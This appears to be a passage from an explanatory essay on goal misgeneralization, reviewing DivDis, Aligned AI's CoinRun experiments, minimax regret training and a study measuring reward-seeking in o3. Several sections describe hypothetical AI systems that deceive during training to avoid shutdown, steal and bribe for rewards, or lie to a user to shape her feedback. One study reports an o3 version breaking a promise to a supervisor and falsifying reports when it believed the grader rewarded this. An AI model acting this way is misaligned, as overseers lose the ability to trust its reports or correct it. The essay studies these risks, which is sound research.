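The benchmark inspired a competition in France, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity*, which opened in January 2023 with DivDis as its baseline. EffiSciences described the task as an especially actionable sub-problem of alignment. Competitors had to classify faces as young or old, with the word "young" or "old" written on each picture. Word and face always matched in the 20,000 labelled pictures, but in only half of about 70,000 unlabelled ones. The rules banned labelling by hand and outside data. A team could find out which feature counted by submitting different classifiers to the leaderboard and seeing which scored better, so the leaderboard took the place of the human.

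DivDis reached 97% accuracy on a practice version that used hair colour instead of age, but only 64% on age, where reading the text alone would give 50%. EffiSciences trained it on only a subset of the age pictures, which may explain part of the gap, but also describes hair colour as much simpler to classify. The mix rate for age was 50%, the ideal value for DivDis, so suitable unlabelled data is not enough when the intended feature is hard to learn and a much easier one is available.

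EffiSciences cites both HappyFaces and DivDis, so even this use of the method outside the company goes back to Aligned AI. Aligned AI did not always link DivDis to goal misgeneralization in its own work. Franklin and colleagues discuss goal misgeneralization, chest drains and CoinRun without citing DivDis, although Armstrong and Gorman co-wrote the paper.

### ACE and the moved coin

Aligned AI moved from images to an agent in September 2023. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used the game in which agents had earlier learned to go right instead of getting the coin. They cite DivDis as related work, in a paragraph on methods that train several models and then choose one. To their knowledge, nobody had applied such methods to reinforcement learning before.

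Aligned AI's own method was ACE, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", which the company describes as proprietary and able to use unlabelled data and diversification. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and recorded which situations earned reward. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places, moving mainly right and saving images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin.

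The researchers then tried both ways of choosing that Armstrong had described to Filan. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two estimated rewards. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one hypothesis rated highly, and picked the one that showed success, which supplied one bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

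The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They also tested a baseline that only moved or jumped right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human's choice | 71.70% |

The baseline's score is high because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident, so Armstrong and colleagues measure improvement over the baseline. The standard agent beat the baseline by 3.63 percentage points, and the best ACE agent beat it by 16.20, more than four times as much.

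The agents' behaviour is better evidence than their scores that the goal itself had changed. In one level, both agents passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. The standard agent kept jumping against the wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, monsters stood beyond the coin. The standard agent stayed on the left, away from them, but the ACE agent went straight to the coin, which would end the level before it reached the monsters.

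Thomas and Eli had objected to Armstrong's plan, arguing that finding the correct extrapolation of a human goal does not make a deep learning system adopt it. The CoinRun result partly answers this objection, because training on the estimated reward did change what the agent pursued, at least in this small game.

ACE also needs no reward in levels that distinguish the true goal from the wrong one, though it does need access to such levels. The training described in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* requires a reliable reward for the true goal in those levels. That paper leaves the case where the true goal is unclear in them to future work.

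The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates these results. The best agent still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels, compared with 40.87% for the standard agent, so ACE eliminated just under a third of the misses. Some of the remaining failures may have come from hard levels rather than a wrong goal. The researchers don't report how an agent trained on the true reward with the coin in random places would score, which they would need to separate the two causes. They also give only one figure for each agent and don't report how much results vary between training runs.

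In the body of the paper, Armstrong and colleagues write that they have shown the problem to be solvable and that ACE could scale to a full solution, but they also call success in one test environment "a good start". The company's public claim was bolder. The headline of Kahn's (2023) *Fortune* article on the CoinRun result attributed the word "breakthrough" to the company.

The result is indirect evidence for DivDis. The paper describes ACE's inputs and outputs but not how ACE forms its two hypotheses, so readers cannot tell whether it penalises mutual information, trains several heads or does something else. The researchers also did not run DivDis on the same levels for comparison.

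## Whether the method could work on the goals of advanced systems

In July 2022, Armstrong and Gorman debated with two sceptics whether work on image classifiers could help to align far more capable systems. Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* reviews more than ten research plans, mostly through imaginary dialogues with the people behind them, but it quotes actual messages from this debate at Armstrong and Gorman's request. The messages concern Aligned AI's approach, including HappyFaces, and do not mention DivDis.

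Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged each plan by whether it addressed a "sharp left turn", a predicted point at which a system's abilities start to generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, expected little overlap between making an image classifier more cautious and making a general AI safe. Bensinger compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator, and feared that calling classifiers "aligned" would give the field a false sense of progress.

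Gorman agreed that aligning general AI is more than a scaled-up version of making narrow systems robust. But nobody knows when or where superintelligence will arise, so Gorman thought researchers had to scale the problem down to something they could study now. Gorman suggested that some of the resulting methods might carry over, but called this "a hopeful statement".

Armstrong argued that a system often learns a simple proxy for its goal that works in ordinary circumstances. The proxy stops matching the goal when the system's model of the world becomes more complicated, because the system gets smarter or its surroundings change. Armstrong wanted every such change in the world model to trigger an update to the reward function. In HappyFaces, the unlabelled pictures stand for the more complicated world model, and producing two classifiers is the first step of the update. Armstrong later told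 Filan that gaining capabilities amounts to improving a world model, so updating a system's goals along with its model would solve part of the alignment problem.

Soares replied that asking for labels on ambiguous data belonged on a list of "shallow alignment ideas that are worth implementing". Such requests can help developers specify a goal if they already know how to make a system pursue it. Soares regarded making a system pursue a specified goal as the core problem, and thought label requests contributed little to understanding it.

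The ACE experiment in CoinRun, a year later, addresses only part of this objection because it changed an agent's goal in a small game without any leap in the agent's abilities. The disagreement also depends on where new abilities will come from. Soares expects many to come from outside training, much as human know-how built up in culture rather than in genes. If they come mainly from training instead, developers could look for new ambiguities at each stage and ask about them.

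A procedure like DivDis could identify the intended goal only if it was among the candidate goals, the unlabelled data included cases where the candidates would lead to different behaviour, and someone could say which behaviour was right.

### Whether the intended goal is among the candidates

The number of possible candidates grows extremely fast. Suppose a situation has *k* yes-or-no features that always match in training, so that either all are present and the label is "good", or all are absent and the label is "bad". There are 2^*k* combinations of features, and the training data label only two of them. Each of the others could be good or bad, so the number of functions that fit every label is

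2^(2^*k* − 2)

The figures below come from this formula, not from the DivDis literature. They include the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the right function, with and without the assumption that it depends on a single feature.

| Features | Functions that fit the labels | Answers needed | Single-feature functions | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
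| 5 | about 1.07 billion | 30 | 5 | 3 |

If the goal could depend on the features in any way, an answer about one combination of features would give no information about the others, and a person would have to label them all. But if the goal depends on a single feature, a well-chosen question can rule out about half the candidates, so even 1,000 features would take only ten answers. Disambiguation queries are therefore efficient largely because of the assumption that the goal depends on one feature.

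Many goals don't fit the assumption that a goal depends on a single feature. Alice's choice of flight depends on price, stops and time of day. In the game with apples and monsters, the agent should favour shields while monsters are present and apples once the monsters are gone. The assumption also requires that anything people treat as one feature is also one feature for the network.

Armstrong was not very worried about the number of possible extrapolations of a concept. Armstrong told Filan that this number keeps growing without adding to the number of useful ones, and that physicists handle a similar problem by describing a room full of atoms statistically. In the example of the AI trained on videos of happy people, Armstrong strongly believed, but had not proved, that making people happy would be among the simpler alternatives to making more videos, and far easier to reach than a goal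 about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that this kind of reliance on a network's tendency to learn some solutions over others is fragile. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that no network was best on both image collections tested, and that a good score on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did not predict success. Adding more heads didn't compensate for the choice of network. With the second-best network on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five. These figures assume that someone always picks the best head.

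A network may also fail to represent the relevant feature at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent seemed unsure what to do, a second agent, trained on levels like these, chose the next move. This always improved performance, but the second agent mostly took over after the first had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when the first came across the coin.

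The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, which requested help when the game's image or the agent's internal activity looked unfamiliar. This worked better, but no method beat requesting help at random moments. To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers directly on the levels with moved coins. The controller given the game's image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's internal representation requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% of the time when it was absent. It had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often were.

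Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, attaching new heads to a finished agent would not recover the intended goal, because the layers below the heads have discarded the information about the coin. DivDis trains the shared body along with the heads, so it could still learn to represent the coin. Doing this with a large pretrained system would mean retraining the network itself.

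The mentor's help was also narrower than an answer to a DivDis query, because the mentor chose individual moves and left the agent's goal unchanged.

### Whether the data contain cases where the goals differ

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, the accuracy of both DivDis and D-BAT fell to chance as conflicts between the features disappeared from the unlabelled data.

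The conflicts also have to suit the network. In an experiment with D-BAT, the researchers kept the labelled images fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones. A simple fully connected network scored 89.2% with one unlabelled set and 55.4% with another. ResNet18, which is designed for images, scored 56.7% with the first set and 77.0% with the second. The researchers expect DivDis to depend similarly on the combination of network and unlabelled data, but they did not test this.

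For an advanced system, the most important cases may not have happened yet. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding assistant whose developers want useful code, but which learns the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its code. At first, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks, so both goals lead to the same actions. They lead to different actions once the assistant can steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click, but a sample of its everyday work would not include that opportunity.

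Developers could instead search for the missing cases or create them, as in training based on minimax regret. The regret of an agent π in a level θ is

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

where *V* is the expected score and the maximum is over all possible agents π′. Suppose the best score in every level is 1, and the true goal conflicts with a wrong one in 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal and scores nothing in those levels still averages 0.99, so ordinary training may accept it. Its regret in those levels is 1, the highest possible, so an adversary that selects levels for high regret will keep presenting them.

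*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that, under ideal conditions, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels.

In practice, the results were good but uneven across the three kinds of maze the paper tested. Ordinary training needed conflicts in about 10% of levels to produce the right goal in two of them, and about 1% in the third. The strongest regret-based method still worked when conflicts occurred in one level in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score, which developers will rarely have. With a practical estimate, the same method did worse than ordinary training in mazes where the agent collects keys to open chests.

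This method creates new levels by editing old ones. In the main tests, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into one where the goals conflicted. When the researchers allowed such edits, the method could prevent misgeneralization even if the original levels contained no conflicts.

This loosens the requirement for suitable data, but developers need a simulator that can build the conflicting situations. For the coding assistant, a written scenario could replace the simulator. Someone would still have to think of the scenario, and the assistant would have to respond to it as it would to a real opportunity.

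### Whether a person's answer can settle the question

A capable system might respond differently if it recognised the scenario as a test. Shah and colleagues compare two highly intelligent systems, one that does its task as intended and one that pursues an unwanted goal. The second system deceptively behaves exactly like the first throughout training, because people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Even perfectly accurate feedback then gives no reason to prefer either system.

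A disambiguation query might not separate a system with the intended goal from a deceptive one. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis for classifiers, whose heads do not know that a person will choose between them. A deceptive system could know this, and would then have a reason to give the approved answer whenever it recognised a query. The two systems would behave differently only when the deceptive one believed it was unsupervised. People can easily say that an AI should not steal when nobody is watching, but that doesn't tell them whether it would steal.

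The human answer can also be wrong, and the system may be the cause. In Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant example, Alice asks for a video call during the pandemic because she doesn't want to get sick. The assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she agrees to meet in a restaurant. Her final answer would count as evidence for the goal she was trying to correct. Armstrong told Filan that human feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards people's real values. That is true, but developers ask for feedback because they can't fully specify those values, so it is hard for them to check whether the feedback is reliable.

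Shah and colleagues think a deceptive system may have a weakness because it must in some sense "know" that its behaviour is unwanted. Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal computation, might detect that knowledge, or another AI might expose it in a debate. But selecting systems that pass an interpretability check could produce one whose deception the check misses.

### Testing a trained model with opposite beliefs

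Language models trained by reinforcement learning are similarly ambiguous. An automated grader scores their work, and a model might learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that more varied training may not separate them, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on the new cases too. Regret-based training would have the same problem if it relied on that grader, since such a model would lose no reward.

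The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the possibilities by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. These implied that the grader preferred one behaviour and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same tasks. If *R* is how often a copy shows behaviour *f*, the measure is

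*R*(grader prefers *f*, other party opposes it) − *R*(grader opposes *f*, other party prefers it)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe both parties' preferences because, in early trials, models that were told only one party's preference often assumed the other party shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since models could recognise that as a test. One model said it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that.

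Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four evaluations. They then tested versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the work. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

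| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version also responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader in a task that tempted it to falsify reports. Its preference for the grader's side on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, grew during training across 14 evaluations. Choices between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

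Planting opposite beliefs resembles a disambiguation query because it creates a case where two explanations of the same training behaviour predict different actions. But the answer comes from the model's own behaviour, so nobody has to label anything. Højmark and colleagues measured which explanation better fitted a single trained model, rather than choosing between candidates, and they did not try to correct the model's goal. A similar test could help check whether a system had really adopted a goal that people had selected by some other method.

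It shares some of DivDis's limits. The researchers chose the possible influences by hand and acknowledge that an influence they left out might affect the model more than the grader does. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. In more complex tasks, models sometimes failed to recall the planted beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs and suppress the behaviour that would reveal its preferences.
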